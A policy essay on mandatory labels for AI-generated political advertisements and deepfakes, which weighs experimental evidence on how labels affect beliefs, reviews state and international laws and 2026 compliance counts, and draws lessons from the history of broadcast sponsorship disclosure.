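# Mandatory labels on AI-generated political content: lessons from sponsorship and endorsement disclosure

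## What must a label do to change what people believe?

A mandatory AI label is a legally required notice that someone made or altered a piece of content with artificial intelligence. In politics, the main targets are campaign advertisements and deepfakes, which are realistic synthetic images, audio or video of a person doing or saying something they did not. The European Union's AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, requires people who make deepfakes with AI to disclose that they did so, and some American states have passed labelling laws for election material. In 2024 the Federal Communications Commission, the American broadcasting regulator, proposed a disclosure rule for political commercials because "voters deserve to know" whether the voices and images are authentic (quoted in Leibowicz 2024, *Lawmakers Push for AI Labels*).

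Governments required notices like this long before AI. American broadcasters have to say who paid for a political advertisement, with a "paid for by" notice (the sponsor line), and people paid to recommend a product have to tell their audience so. These requirements are all disclosure mandates, laws that make a speaker, broadcaster or platform attach specified information to a message.

### Why lawmakers choose disclosure

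In *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure*, Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2010) found several hundred disclosure statutes in California, Michigan and Illinois alone. The American laws they list cover subjects from payday loans to dog breeding, and they note that campaign finance regulation had by then shrunk to little more than disclosure. They argue that disclosure is popular because it requires so little of legislatures. A mandate costs the treasury almost nothing. It seems only to add information to an existing exchange, and it leaves prices, quality and the final decision alone. Businesses rarely resist much, since they prefer disclosure to harsher regulation. The Truth in Lending Act of 1968, which requires lenders to state their interest rates and fees, passed the Senate by 92 votes to none. If a mandate does not work, lawmakers can conclude that the notice needs better wording.

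A ban on deceptive AI content would be much harder to write than a rule about how content was made. Under a ban, a government office or a social media company would have to decide during an election which items deceive. Leibowicz, who works on media integrity at the Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition, thinks policymakers are wise not to leave such judgments to a few platforms, but she doubts that "AI or not" is the right question. In 2024 Meta began putting a "Made with AI" label on photographs, and users complained when it appeared on pictures they had barely edited, for instance by extending a background. Meta changed the wording to "AI Info". Conversely, a real recording of a president with a single AI-made profanity added would contain very little AI but could mislead many people.

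### Informing, correcting and deterring

At a workshop that the Partnership on AI held with the American standards agency NIST in March 2024, some industry participants questioned what the goal of labelling was. Labelling has at least three possible goals, and a label could achieve one without helping to achieve the others.

A label can aim to tell viewers how content was made, whatever they conclude from it. It can also aim to correct false beliefs, so that people who see a fabricated event do not think it happened. Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2023) distinguish these aims in *Labeling AI-Generated Content*, an MIT policy brief, and point out that they call for different wording. A process label, such as "AI-generated", states how someone made the content. A harm label, such as "Misleading" or "Manipulated", warns that the content may deceive. Process labels are often easier for platforms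 to apply, because they can establish how an image was made more easily than whether it is true, and people who distrust fact-checkers may accept a neutral description. But process labels also mark plenty of harmless content, and they miss misleading content that involves no AI, such as an old clip with a false caption.

The remaining aim is deterrence. Ben-Shahar and Schneider say one purpose of disclosure is to keep the better-informed party from abusing its position. In politics, a labelling rule might deter a campaign from making a fake at all, either because the label would make the fake ineffective or because omitting the label carries a penalty. This could work even if no voter ever read a label. Deterrence is very hard to measure, because the evidence would be advertisements that were never made, and a survey experiment that shows people labelled content cannot detect it.

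### The chain from law to belief

Correcting a false belief is the most demanding aim, because five things have to go right in sequence:

1. The law covers the item.
2. The speaker complies and attaches the label.
3. The viewer notices the label.
4. The viewer understands it.
5. The viewer revises a belief.

The law's scope and speakers' compliance determine coverage, the share of AI-made items that carry a label. Whether a label then changes beliefs depends on the viewer.

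Models of this kind are common in research on persuasion. In *The VERB™ Campaign Logic Model*, Huhman, Heitzler and Wong (2004) describe one by the psychologist William McGuire, in which people attend to a message, understand it and then accept it, with some of the audience dropping out at each stage. Huhman and colleagues used it to plan a US government campaign to get children aged nine to thirteen to exercise more. They concluded that a campaign needs very high exposure to produce any measurable change in the population.

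The arithmetic is simple, and the following figures are invented to show it. Suppose a law covers every AI-made political advertisement, and speakers comply for 60% of them. Half of the viewers of a labelled advertisement notice the label, and 70% of those who notice it understand it. Then

0.60 × 0.50 × 0.70 = 0.21

so the label reaches 21% of viewers. If half of these revise a belief, the mandate has changed about one mind in ten. If the law covers only 80% of AI-made advertisements to begin with, the 21% falls to about 17%.

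Because the shares multiply, raising the lowest one offers the largest possible gain. In the invented example, a label so prominent that everyone noticed it would double the reach to 42%, whereas a label understood by everyone who noticed it would raise the reach only to 30%. Redesigning the label could not raise the reach above 60%, because 40% of the advertisements carry no label.

The calculation assumes that labels are missing at random, which overstates the mandate's effect. Wittenberg and colleagues note in a policy brief that the people whose use of AI is likely to do the most harm are also the least likely to label it voluntarily, and that detection software can miss new kinds of fakes. If 90 of 100 AI-made advertisements use AI to tidy a background and carry a label, while the other 10 attribute invented words to an opponent and carry none, coverage is 90% but the mandate has not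 corrected any false beliefs.

There is evidence that each of the later links fails too. *Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) tested labels shown as a small banner below an image. Some respondents admitted that they had not noticed the banner at first glance, although they were looking at a single post rather than a real feed, which is far more crowded.

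Wittenberg and colleagues' 2023 brief describes surveys in the United States, Brazil, India, Mexico and China that asked people how well nine labelling terms fitted twenty types of content. Respondents most consistently connected "AI-generated" with content made using AI, whether or not it was misleading, and "Manipulated" with misleading content, however it was made. So people do understand the terms to mean different things, though the meanings can vary between countries. Chinese respondents took "artificial" on its own to mean that a human had made the content.

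People can accept that a video is fake and still believe what it shows. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, made a deepfake of a fictional local official admitting to taking a bribe. In their first experiment, 75 people watched it after reading a warning that this particular video was a deepfake. Afterwards 52 agreed that it was fake, but 28 of those 52 still judged the official guilty because of what he said in it. In a control group of 100, who saw a version with the incriminating words drowned out by noise, 12 judged him guilty from the video. Only 24 of the 75 warned viewers, about a third, both accepted that the video was fake and did not use it to find him guilty, even though all of them had read the warning beforehand.

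The groups were small, and because the official was a fictional character, some participants may have been answering a question about the story, which Clark and Lewandowsky concede they cannot rule out. Even so, about half of those who accepted the warning did the same in a later experiment with a different video, in which a vegan influencer confessed to eating meat.

Whether a label changes viewers' beliefs may also depend on who issued it. *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings* reports that a warning does not enable people to spot the flaws themselves by looking closer. They have to trust whoever issued the warning, and in a campaign they may suspect that the issuer has taken a side.

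Ben-Shahar and Schneider think that all disclosure has this problem, and that success takes an "impossibly long series of unlikely achievements". The Regulatory Review's *Defending Disclosure* replies that they overreach and ignore many situations in which disclosure seems to work. Much of their evidence concerns mortgages, surgery and contracts, where the notice is long and the decision complicated. An AI label is a few words about one fact, so their complaint about overload has less force here. Their point about accumulation still applies, because lawmakers consider each notice separately, but viewers see them all at once and must divide their attention among them.

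### Which belief?

Even a label that passes every step in the chain may change one outcome but not another. Researchers measure at least five: belief that a depicted event happened, agreement with an argument, opinion of the candidate, intention to share, and discernment, the ability to tell true claims from false ones.

Wittenberg and colleagues found that labels affected belief and sharing differently. In October 2023 they showed each of 3,223 Americans one social media post with a misleading AI-made image, either unlabelled or with one of several labels. An "AI-Generated" label lowered belief in the post's claims by 0.14 standard deviations (SD), with a 95% confidence interval from 0.03 to 0.24. The SD measures how widely answers spread around the average, so the label lowered the average answer by about a seventh of that spread. Researchers usually call an effect of 0.2 SD small. The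 confidence interval is, roughly, the range of true effects that fit the data, and if it includes zero, the label may have had no effect.

For intention to share, the estimated effect was a drop of 0.04 SD, with an interval from a drop of 0.15 to a rise of 0.08. This rules out a large effect on sharing but does not prove that the label has none. The effect is not large because people share things that are funny or concern them personally, and a picture of the Pope in a strange coat can be just as funny to someone who knows it is fake.

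It is even harder for a label to change whether people agree with an argument. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written message in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Support rose by 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. Of the participants told that an expert AI model had written the message, 94.6% believed it, so nearly all of them had noticed and understood the label. Yet their support differed from that of people who saw no label by only 0.11 points, with an interval from −1.73 to 1.96. Knowing who wrote an argument does not make its reasons any better or worse. A video of a man confessing is different, because its force depends on the confession having really taken place in front of a camera.

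The same split can appear within one study. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025), a survey experiment on a nationally representative sample of 3,861 British adults, found that a label made a news article about a proposed policy seem less accurate but left support for the policy unchanged. In the two online experiments on political images reported in *It Works When It Works*, labels mostly succeeded in informing viewers but did not correct their beliefs. They convinced people that humans had played less part in making an image, whether or not this was so, but did not change even how true people thought the image was.

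Viewers can think less of a candidate because of content they know is fake. Clark and Lewandowsky also asked whether their fictional official was suitable for a public position. On a scale from −3 to +3, where higher meant less suitable, viewers who had received the deepfake warning rated him 1.45 on average, against 0.13 in the control group. A label may also reduce trust in, or support for, the candidate whose own campaign ran the advertisement, an effect known as the label penalty.

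Discernment needs to be considered separately from belief, because a label can reduce belief in false posts simply by making people doubt posts in general. Suppose, again with invented figures, that viewers rate the credibility of true posts at 60 out of 100 and false ones at 40, and that labels on AI-made posts of both kinds lower these ratings to 50 and 30. Viewers now believe the false posts less, but they also believe the true posts less, and the gap is still 20 points, so they are no better at telling the two apart. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* describes how this can happen when viewers confuse whether an image is authentic with whether the claim beside it is true. An experiment that uses only false posts, as Wittenberg and colleagues' did, cannot detect this effect.

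Most of these experiments also start with a labelled item already in front of a viewer. The average drop of 0.14 SD includes people who overlooked the banner, but it applies only if every such post is labelled. If only 60% were, the invented figure used earlier, the average effect across all of them would be about 0.08 SD. It would be smaller still if labelling some posts made the other 40% more believable. Earlier research on fact-checking has found that warnings on some false claims can have this effect on the rest, which is known as the implied truth effect.

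## What do laws on AI-generated political content require, and are they obeyed?

By mid-October, the Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks political advertising, had identified 220 political advertisements in the 2026 American midterm elections made at least partly with AI. Only 27% of them carried a disclaimer, far below the 60% in that invented example, as Greenwood (2026) reports in *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads*. Some of the unlabeled ads may have broken the law, but many probably did not, because some states do not require a label, and others require one only for realistic fakes, only near an election or only in certain races.

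### American state laws

California and Texas passed the first state laws on election deepfakes in 2019, and most of the others date from 2024 or later. Ballotpedia's *State of Deepfake Legislation 2025 Annual Report* (2025) found that the number of states with laws on political deepfakes rose from 21 to 28 during 2025. The National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL) counted 31 in June 2026, according to AI policy scholar Stefani Langehennig's *As AI political deepfake advertisements go viral, state lawmakers struggle* (Kansas Press Association, 2026). Of those states, 28 required disclosure, while Maryland, Minnesota and Texas prohibited certain election deepfakes even if they carried a label. Greenwood instead counts 30 states that require a disclaimer.

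Disclosure laws allow fabricated campaign messages that carry a label. Louisiana's law of June 2026 requires a clear warning on print, online or broadcast campaign messages that use AI to show a candidate doing or saying something they never did or said. A sponsor who adds the warning meets that requirement however false the message is, although other laws may still apply. Omitting the warning can bring a fine of up to $2,000, up to two years in prison, or both, if the message damaged the candidate's reputation or deceived voters. The law does not cover candidates for federal office, such as those running for Congress.

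Maryland's law, in force since 1 June 2026, bans some deepfakes even if they are labelled. Prosecutors must prove that the accused knowingly or recklessly made or circulated the deepfake, that it is false in a way that matters, and that the aim was something like swaying a person's vote. They must also prove actual or intended harm to a voter, a potential voter or a ballot petition, and the law does not define harm. Misleading people about a candidate is therefore not automatically a crime, and the ban may reach fewer videos than a simple labelling rule would. The maximum penalty is five years in prison and a $5,000 fine. Minnesota bans unauthorised deepfakes of candidates circulated with intent to injure the candidate or influence the election, according to WashU Law's *Political Media*.

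Few of these laws seem to provide for routine checks. Kuckuk (2025), who works for the NCSL, told Vermont legislators that April that it was unclear what administrative work such laws would need. Enforcement in 2026 has often started with a complaint from a political opponent.

### Michigan, New York and Oregon

Michigan has two separate requirements. The broader one, in the Michigan Campaign Finance Act, applies to paid advertisements about a candidate or ballot question that contain images, audio or video generated "in whole or substantially" with AI. It requires a process label, meaning one that depends on how the content was made, whether or not the content could fool anyone. An AI-drawn cartoon of an opponent needs a label unless one of the statute's exceptions applies, but a deceptively edited clip made without AI does not. The statute leaves some cases unclear, such as whether an AI-extended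 background makes an advertisement "substantially" AI-generated.

The duty falls on whoever creates, first publishes or first distributes the advertisement, so a voter who shares it later is not liable. The notice must be clear and conspicuous, and on a printed advertisement its letters must be at least as large as most of the other text. On television, the bill required letters of that size to stay on screen for at least four seconds, according to Gander Newsroom's *Michigan to join effort to regulate deepfake political ads* (2023). In audio, the notice must last at least three seconds and come at the beginning or end. Recorded telephone messages must include a sentence that Michigan's *2023 PA 0263* (2023) supplies word for word. Violations of the advertising rule bring civil fines.

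Michigan's other requirement is in its election law and covers only "materially deceptive media". FindLaw's *Michigan Election Law § 168.932f* gives a definition with three conditions, all of which must hold:

- The image, audio or video falsely depicts a person engaging in speech or conduct.
- A reasonable viewer or listener would wrongly believe that the person did it.
- AI produced it.

The deepfake rule requires a separate disclaimer in the 90 days before an election, telling the audience that the depicted speech or conduct did not occur. This is much closer to a correction than to a statement about how the content was made. The campaign finance rule would not cover a fake confession posted for free on a candidate's own page, because the post is not a paid advertisement, but the deepfake rule could apply if it appeared within the 90 days. If the same post appeared six months before the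 vote, neither rule would apply.

New York also limits its labelling requirement to "materially deceptive media" in political communications, and it exempts parody and satire. The label must describe the image, video or audio as manipulated. A candidate whose voice or likeness appears in unlabelled deceptive media can ask a court to stop its distribution.

Oregon's Senate Bill 1571, passed in 2024 with large majorities from both parties, likewise requires campaigns to describe the material as manipulated. It applies to "a depiction that a reasonable person would believe is of a real individual" but that shows something that did not actually occur (VanderHart, 2026, *Over-the-top AI campaign ads will test Oregon disclosure law*). The law exempts satire and parody. The Secretary of State's office investigates and can take violations to court, where a judge can impose a fine of up to $10,000.

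People tend to associate the word "Manipulated" with misleading content, so a New York or Oregon notice should suggest more strongly that the content is false than a Michigan advertising notice does. But New York and Oregon can use the stronger word only because they require it only on realistic fakes, so an official or judge must decide what a reasonable person would believe. Michigan's advertising rule avoids most of that dispute, but it requires the same notice on harmless material as on deceptive material.

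States also may not be able to impose these duties on campaigns for Congress. Michigan's statute expressly covers candidates for federal office, but the law firm Elias Law Group warns that the Federal Election Campaign Act may override it. Louisiana avoids that problem by excluding federal candidates, which leaves some of the most expensive races uncovered.

### No federal requirement

The FCC's 2024 proposal would have made broadcasters, cable operators and satellite services ask political advertisers whether their commercials contained AI-generated content, announce the answer on air and record it in their public files. It would not have covered advertisements that ran only on social media, and it did not become a rule. *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026), a guide by the law firm Wiley, found that federal law still did not regulate political deepfake advertisements as of June. In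 September, the Wesleyan Media Project still found no federal law requiring a disclaimer.

The FCC did take a narrower step in early 2024, banning AI-generated voices in robocalls days after New Hampshire voters received one that imitated President Biden's voice (Tuquero 2024, *'Not the AI election'*). The Federal Election Commission, which enforces campaign finance law, declined to write a new rule that year. It said the existing ban on fraudulently posing as another campaign applies whatever technology is used.

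The AI Ads Act (2026), a Senate bill introduced on 27 July 2026, would add a similar point to the Federal Election Campaign Act. It would make clear that the ban on fraudulent misrepresentation of campaign authority, and on fraudulent fundraising, includes misrepresentation through AI-generated content. The ban concerns who is speaking or collecting money, so it is a poor fit for an openly sponsored advertisement that attributes invented words to an opponent.

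In 2025 the House version of a large budget bill included a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI models, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. Had the moratorium become law, campaigns might have used it to challenge state disclosure laws.

### Rules outside the United States

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies that build AI systems to mark the output in a form that software can detect. Anyone who uses such a system professionally to make a deepfake must disclose that the content is artificial, whether or not it is political. New York and Oregon exempt satire, but the Act requires disclosure even on evidently satirical or fictional work, in a way that does not spoil the work. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these duties, though the European Commission has sought more time for builders whose systems were already on the market. A voluntary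 code of practice, first drafted in late 2025, is meant to give companies detailed methods for marking and labelling.

China's labelling rules took effect on 1 September 2025 and cover AI-generated content in general. They require a visible label and a hidden one in the metadata, the descriptive information stored inside a file. Platforms must check uploaded files for the hidden label and tell users what they find. If a platform finds no hidden label but detects signs of AI, it must mark the content as suspected AI-generated.

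Brazil and South Korea have rules written for elections. Since 2024, Brazil's Superior Electoral Court, which sets campaign rules, has required a prominent notice on campaign material made with AI, except for minor technical touch-ups. It bans deepfakes outright, and a candidate who uses one can lose the right to stand or, after winning, the seat. South Korea bans realistic AI-made campaign deepfakes, even labelled ones, in the 90 days before an election and requires a label on them at other times.

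The American state laws rely almost entirely on speakers to disclose their use of AI. China's rules, and to a lesser extent Europe's, are meant to make a label appear even if the speaker says nothing. That should increase labeling among ordinary users, who have no reason to remove a label. It helps less against a campaign that deliberately uses software that adds no label, or removes the label afterwards. Brazil's penalty, losing a seat, is much more frightening to a politician than a fine of a few thousand dollars.

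### How many advertisements carried a label?

The Wesleyan Media Project published its first count in May 2026 and updated it as the campaign went on. Spending estimates come from AdImpact, a company that tracks advertising.

| Date of count | AI-made ads identified | Spending on them | Ads with an AI disclaimer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 May 2026 | 33 | $19.7 million | 48% |
| 4 September 2026 | 164 | just under $80 million | 31% |
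| mid-October 2026 | 220 | more than $137 million | 27% |

The project had found less than $50,000 of spending on such advertisements in the whole 2024 cycle. After the 2026 election, Deck (2026), in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*, put the midterm total at $187 million, with 90% of the advertisements coming from Republican-affiliated groups. In a November 2025 study cited by PolitiFact, political actors had still worried that the media and the public would react badly to the technology.

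In the September count from the Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026), 69% of the advertisements had no disclaimer, and these accounted for 78% of the spending. With 164 advertisements and roughly $80 million in total spending, that is about $550,000 for each unlabelled advertisement and $350,000 for each labelled one. If spending roughly tracks how often people saw an advertisement, labels appeared in an even smaller share of viewings than of advertisements.

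The headline of an Associated Press article from the same month, Goldin's *AI ads are popular in the 2026 midterms* (2026), added that state laws had not stopped a lack of disclosure. That is true, but it does not mean that 69% of sponsors broke the law. *We've tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI-generated political ads* (Franz and Ridout, 2026), by two of the Wesleyan Media Project's directors, attributes much of the missing disclosure to the patchwork of state laws. An advertisement may have run in a state with no labelling law, before the legal window opened, or in a federal race that the state law leaves out. It may also have used AI for scenery or an obvious caricature, which many of the laws do not cover. The Kansas Press Association article also notes that the count includes uses of AI well beyond deceptive impersonation and does not establish how many advertisements violated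 a law.

The violation rate could be lower or higher than 69%. Suppose researchers find 100 AI-made advertisements, 30 of them labelled, and the law required a label on only 40 of the 100. If 25 of those 40 carried a label, sponsors broke the law in 15 cases out of 40, or 38%. If only 4 of the 40 did, and the other 26 labels were voluntary, the rate would be 90%. The unlabelled share is 70% in both cases. To calculate a violation rate, someone would have to check each advertisement against the law of the state where it ran.

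The search method also affects how common disclosure appears to be. For the May count in the Wesleyan Media Project's *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* (2026), researchers followed news reports, searched for advertisements with an AI disclaimer and watched for deepfakes. Searching for disclaimers finds labelled advertisements more easily than unlabelled ones, which makes disclosure look more common than it is. News coverage could have the opposite effect, since a journalist is more likely to write about a realistic fake that carries no warning.

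The count leaves out AI use that was neither disclosed nor noticed, which is probably a large category. Greenwood cites a survey by the American Association of Political Consultants in which 83% of political professionals used AI tools for work at least once a week, up from 59% a year earlier. They use the tools for tasks such as voiceovers and scripts, which leave little trace on screen. The share of AI-assisted advertisements with a label is therefore likely to be below 27%, although many of the uncounted ones would be harmless and outside the law.

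These biases make the apparent decline from 48% to 27% hard to interpret. In May, 16 of the 33 advertisements had labels, and in September about 51 of 164 did. If the later lists kept all the earlier entries, only about 35 of the 131 advertisements added over the summer had a label (27%), and only about 9 of the 56 added between September and mid-October (one in six). Sponsors may have become less willing to label as the election approached, or as they saw others getting away without it. But the project's own staff had only just begun to flag advertisements that looked AI-made in May, and by September this was a regular part of the search. Continued flagging would find more of the unlabelled advertisements that a search for disclaimers misses, so the labelled share would fall even if sponsors' behaviour did not change.

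As an estimate of what viewers saw, rather than of who broke the law, the figures are more useful. It makes no difference to a viewer whether a missing label was illegal. Taking the 22% of spending that went to labelled advertisements in September as a rough measure of coverage, and keeping the invented shares for noticing (50%) and understanding (70%), the label would reach

0.22 × 0.50 × 0.70 = 0.077

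or about 8% of viewers, against 21% when coverage was 60%.

The University of Kansas' *Study finds only about half of AI-generated ads are labeled as such* (2023) describes an analysis of 1,375 AI-generated commercial advertisements that automated systems had placed on social media, news sites, search engines and video platforms. About half carried a label. This is weak evidence about political compliance today, because the advertisements predate the recent wave of state laws and promoted products rather than attacking opponents. It does suggest that labelling is also patchy outside politics.

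### Three cases from 2026

Bruce Blakeman, the Republican candidate for governor of New York in 2026, used AI videos heavily against the Democratic governor, Kathy Hochul. Newsday identified at least 17 videos posted between 1 January and 17 July that appeared to contain AI-generated content. Many had a disclosure at the end, and some had none. Jay Jacobs, who chairs the state Democratic committee, complained to the State Board of Elections that Blakeman was violating the disclosure law. He also argued that the board should not let a campaign that flouted the law receive public matching funds, which New York adds to small donations.

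The videos showed Hochul and New York City's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, as *South Park* characters, thieves, professional movers and basketball players. Blakeman's campaign called them clear examples of satire. That is a strong defence of the cartoons. Nobody would take a *South Park* character for a recording of the governor, so such a video would hardly count as materially deceptive even if New York had no satire exemption. A photorealistic scene of Hochul stealing something is harder to judge, because viewers who know it is a joke about taxes might still not know which parts are real. Whether the exemption covers it could depend on whether a regulator cares more that viewers get the joke or that they can tell what is real. If the videos had run as paid advertisements, Jacobs would have had an easier complaint under Michigan's advertising rule, where the only question would be whether AI substantially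 made them.

Oregon's law took effect before the 2024 election but was untested until Jonathan Lockwood ran in the 2026 Republican primary for a congressional seat. Lockwood posted a series of unlabelled AI videos on Facebook. In one, the Democratic representative Janelle Bynum, wearing an exaggerated McDonald's uniform, hands the keys of a girls' locker room to a drag queen. In another, Bynum has claws and Governor Tina Kotek has glowing red eyes as they torment children in what looks like a Satanic ritual. The second video had more than 300,000 views by early July.

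Mary Doyle, a Democratic candidate in a different district, asked for an investigation on 15 May. Lockwood denied breaking the law, pointed to its exclusion for satire and parody, and called it an unconstitutional restriction on speech. A federal court has already accepted that objection against one of California's election deepfake laws. VanderHart found it hard to imagine anyone believing the scenes, and commenters on both videos had pointed out that they were AI. Oregon's law did not require disclosure if a reasonable person would not believe the scenes.

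Some of Lockwood's other posts are less cartoonish. One appeared to show black-clad rioters swarming Trump supporters in Portland, and viewers could more easily mistake it for real footage. But Oregon's definition requires the depiction of a real individual, and a crowd of invented people may not qualify. The law may therefore not cover the clip most likely to mislead viewers about an event.

A second Oregon investigation concerned a candidate for the Deschutes County Commission who may have used AI-generated images of herself in campaign materials. Disclosure laws can cover flattering fakes as well as attacks. In a poll of likely 2026 voters that Greenwood cites, 84% objected to a campaign using AI to imitate its own candidate's voice, and 95% objected to a fake video that shows an opponent saying things they never said.

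Lockwood had lost the primary by the time the state's investigation became public, and on 9 July officials had still not decided whether to go to court. A $10,000 fine would have come too late to inform voters in that primary. It might deter later candidates, but only those who think the fine outweighs the benefit of the publicity. A label may also reduce a campaign's support, which is another reason to leave it off.

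The third case, a Republican attack video in the Texas Senate race, did carry a label. The video showed an AI version of the Democrat James Talarico appearing to comment fondly on his own words. The Slop's *Reality Optional* describes the "AI GENERATED" notice as small, faint text in the bottom corner. Hany Farid, a digital forensics specialist at the University of California, Berkeley, called the fake "hyper-realistic" and noticed only a slight mismatch between sound and picture.

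Texas did not require even that much. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that a bill to require disclosure in political advertisements that use AI, or that substantially alter real images, passed the state House in 2025 but stalled in the Senate. The state's 2019 ban on election deepfakes applies only in the 30 days before a vote. The Talarico notice was therefore not made to comply with a Texas labelling law. It is also the sort of notice that Michigan's lettering rule aims to prevent, because viewers watching a face talk can easily miss small type in a corner. A count that records only whether an advertisement has a disclaimer would still group it with advertisements that state their use of AI in large letters.

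## What did sponsorship-identification law achieve?

No rule governed the size of the faint "AI GENERATED" notice on the Talarico video. For televised advertisements about candidates, the FCC's *Sponsorship identification; list retention; related requirements* (2021) requires the letters naming the sponsor to be at least 4% of the picture's height and to stay on screen for at least four seconds. American broadcasters have had to name their sponsors since 1927, so regulators have had time to settle such details.

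The law has been fairly good at getting a sponsor's name on the air but much worse at making that name informative. This is especially so in politics, where a group can pick a name that hides its backers and the station only has to repeat it.

### From postage rates to payola

Congress based sponsorship identification for broadcasting on postal law. In 1912 it had required publishers who used subsidised postage to mark paid articles as advertisements. *Unmasking Hidden Commercials in Broadcasting* (Kielbowicz and Lawson, 2004) describes how legislators expected broadcasters to disguise advertising in the same way. The Radio Act of 1927 therefore required stations to announce who had paid for or furnished a programme. Representative Emanuel Celler also wanted stations to call such material "advertising", but his proposal failed. Listeners would learn the source of a programme but have to judge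 for themselves whether it was advertising, much as viewers today must judge the nature of content that carries a process label.

For almost twenty years the rule was rarely needed, because companies that paid for radio shows put their names in the titles and repeated them throughout. In 1939–40 the FCC handled three complaints.

Political sponsors were less eager to be named. In the 1940s some stations carried a series by the National Association of Manufacturers, a business lobby, without acknowledging the source. Other programmes came from a "Citizens Committee" or a "Civic League". During the 1944 election, stations played recorded messages from the national parties and called them "political announcements". That December the FCC wrote its first detailed rules, which required stations to identify the source of political programmes at the beginning and end, and to keep the names of a sponsoring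 group's leaders on file for the public.

In 1958 the manufacturers' association paid a Washington television station to make daily films of Senate hearings about a strike at Kohler, a maker of plumbing fixtures. The association offered the films to other stations for $475, then gave them away when the stations declined. The script credited the Washington station. Some stations never dealt with the association, because they picked up the films from another broadcaster's feed. In decisions covering at least 28 stations, the FCC demanded the "highest degree of diligence" for political material. But it concluded that no station had wilfully broken the rules, and it only put a note in each station's licence file.

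The payola scandal began the following year, when a House committee investigating rigged quiz shows learned that record companies were secretly paying disc jockeys to play their songs. Payments ranged from a few dollars to hundreds of dollars a song, and some disc jockeys more than doubled their salaries with them. Kielbowicz and Lawson attribute the FCC's earlier inaction partly to its closeness to the industry. The FCC's chairman, John Doerfer, resigned in March 1960 after Congress learned that he had lied about his contacts with a broadcasting company.

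The FCC then became stricter and announced that even an ordinary free record required an on-air notice. It received about 500 comments, and at an industry convention five commissioners gave four different explanations of the policy. Congress overruled the FCC in the *Communications Act Amendments, 1960*. A station may now use free records and props without an announcement if any mention of the product is "reasonably related" to its use in the programme. For example, a station showing a travel film supplied by a bus company must tell viewers who supplied it if the company's bus keeps reappearing, but not if one passes briefly along a road.

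Lawyers for the broadcasters helped to write both the exemption and 27 worked examples, and the FCC later added nine more. AI laws will need similar examples. Michigan's "substantially" and Brazil's exception for minor technical touch-ups raise the same problem of how much alteration is enough to require a label, and a campaign that uses AI to extend the background of an image cannot find the answer in either law.

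### Who must tell whom

The 1960 amendments also created section 508 of the Communications Act, which covers payments the station may not know about. If a clothing company pays a producer to put its jacket on a presenter, both must disclose the payment before the broadcast, and the information must be passed up the chain to the station. According to the FCC, anyone who conceals the payment commits payola, a crime that carries a fine of up to $10,000, a year in prison, or both.

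Section 317, the descendant of the 1927 rule, sets the station's duties. The U.S. Code's *Announcement of payment for broadcast* requires a station to use "reasonable diligence" to get the information needed to identify the sponsor from its employees and the people it deals with directly, and to announce the sponsor at the time of the broadcast. An ordinary commercial can satisfy the rule by naming the product, as long as this makes the sponsor clear. A group that pays for political material must also give the station a list of its chief executives or directors, which the station keeps open to the public for two years.

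Stations also keep a political file, now online, that records requests to buy time for candidates and national issues, along with dates and prices. Hardly any viewers will look at it during an advertisement, but journalists, researchers and rival campaigns can use it to find spending that a four-second line could not explain. The FCC's unadopted 2024 proposal on AI would have put advertisers' answers about AI in the same kind of file. Such a record would let researchers count labelled advertisements without spotting them one by one, even if every viewer missed the label.

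American AI laws mostly lack the other half of this system, a gatekeeper such as a broadcaster, which has a licence it could lose, a known address and a contract with whoever bought the time. Jonathan Lockwood needed no station's permission because he posted his AI videos on Facebook himself. A disclosure chain like section 508's would require a consultant who cloned a voice to tell the campaign, and the campaign to tell the broadcaster or platform. That would help with careless sponsors and with consultants who keep quiet about their methods, but not where the campaign commissioned the fake and wants to hide it.

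### What the FCC punishes

The biggest cases have involved paid material that looked like something else, usually news. Sinclair Broadcast Group, one of the largest American television companies, produced news-style segments and half-hour programmes for the Huntsman Cancer Foundation. They ran more than 1,700 times in 2016 without proper identification, on 64 Sinclair stations and 13 others, according to NBC Washington's *FCC Proposes $13.4M Fine for TV Station Owner Sinclair*. Sinclair apparently did not tell the 13 outside stations that the material was paid for, so they could not have told their viewers.

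According to the law firm Davis+Gilbert, the FCC calculated Sinclair's fine by taking a base of $4,000 for each of 1,723 apparent violations, or $6,892,000, and nearly doubling it to $13,376,200. That was more than three times the next largest fine under the sponsorship rules. The two Democratic commissioners wanted more than $82 million, or about $48,000 per broadcast instead of about $7,800. Sinclair (2017) blamed human error and said no viewer had suffered harm. In 2020 it agreed to pay $48 million to settle this case and two other investigations.

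Smaller cases follow the same pattern. A Las Vegas television station paid $115,000 for broadcasting commercials for local car dealers as news reports, according to Radio Ink. Payola also continued after the 1960 law. The FCC opened investigations of four large radio companies in 2006, and the companies paid $12.5 million between them. The law firm Arnold & Porter (2019) cites the orders on CBS Radio and Citadel that followed in 2007.

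These penalties show that the FCC will act when a station does not disclose a payment, at least once someone has found it. They do not show how much hidden sponsorship remains, just as a count of AI advertisements misses the ones nobody recognised. The FCC's method of calculating penalties is still useful for AI laws because it counts each broadcast, so the penalty rises with exposure. By contrast, Oregon's maximum fine of $10,000, imposed once on a video with 300,000 views, would cost its maker about three cents a view.

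### A true name that explains nothing

FCC rules require a station to disclose the "true identity" of whoever pays. If the buyer is acting for someone else, and the station knows this or could find out with reasonable diligence, the announcement must name that person. Read literally, the rules should expose most front groups. In 1946 the FCC told stations to investigate the source of the money when a speaker wanted to buy more airtime than he could plausibly afford.

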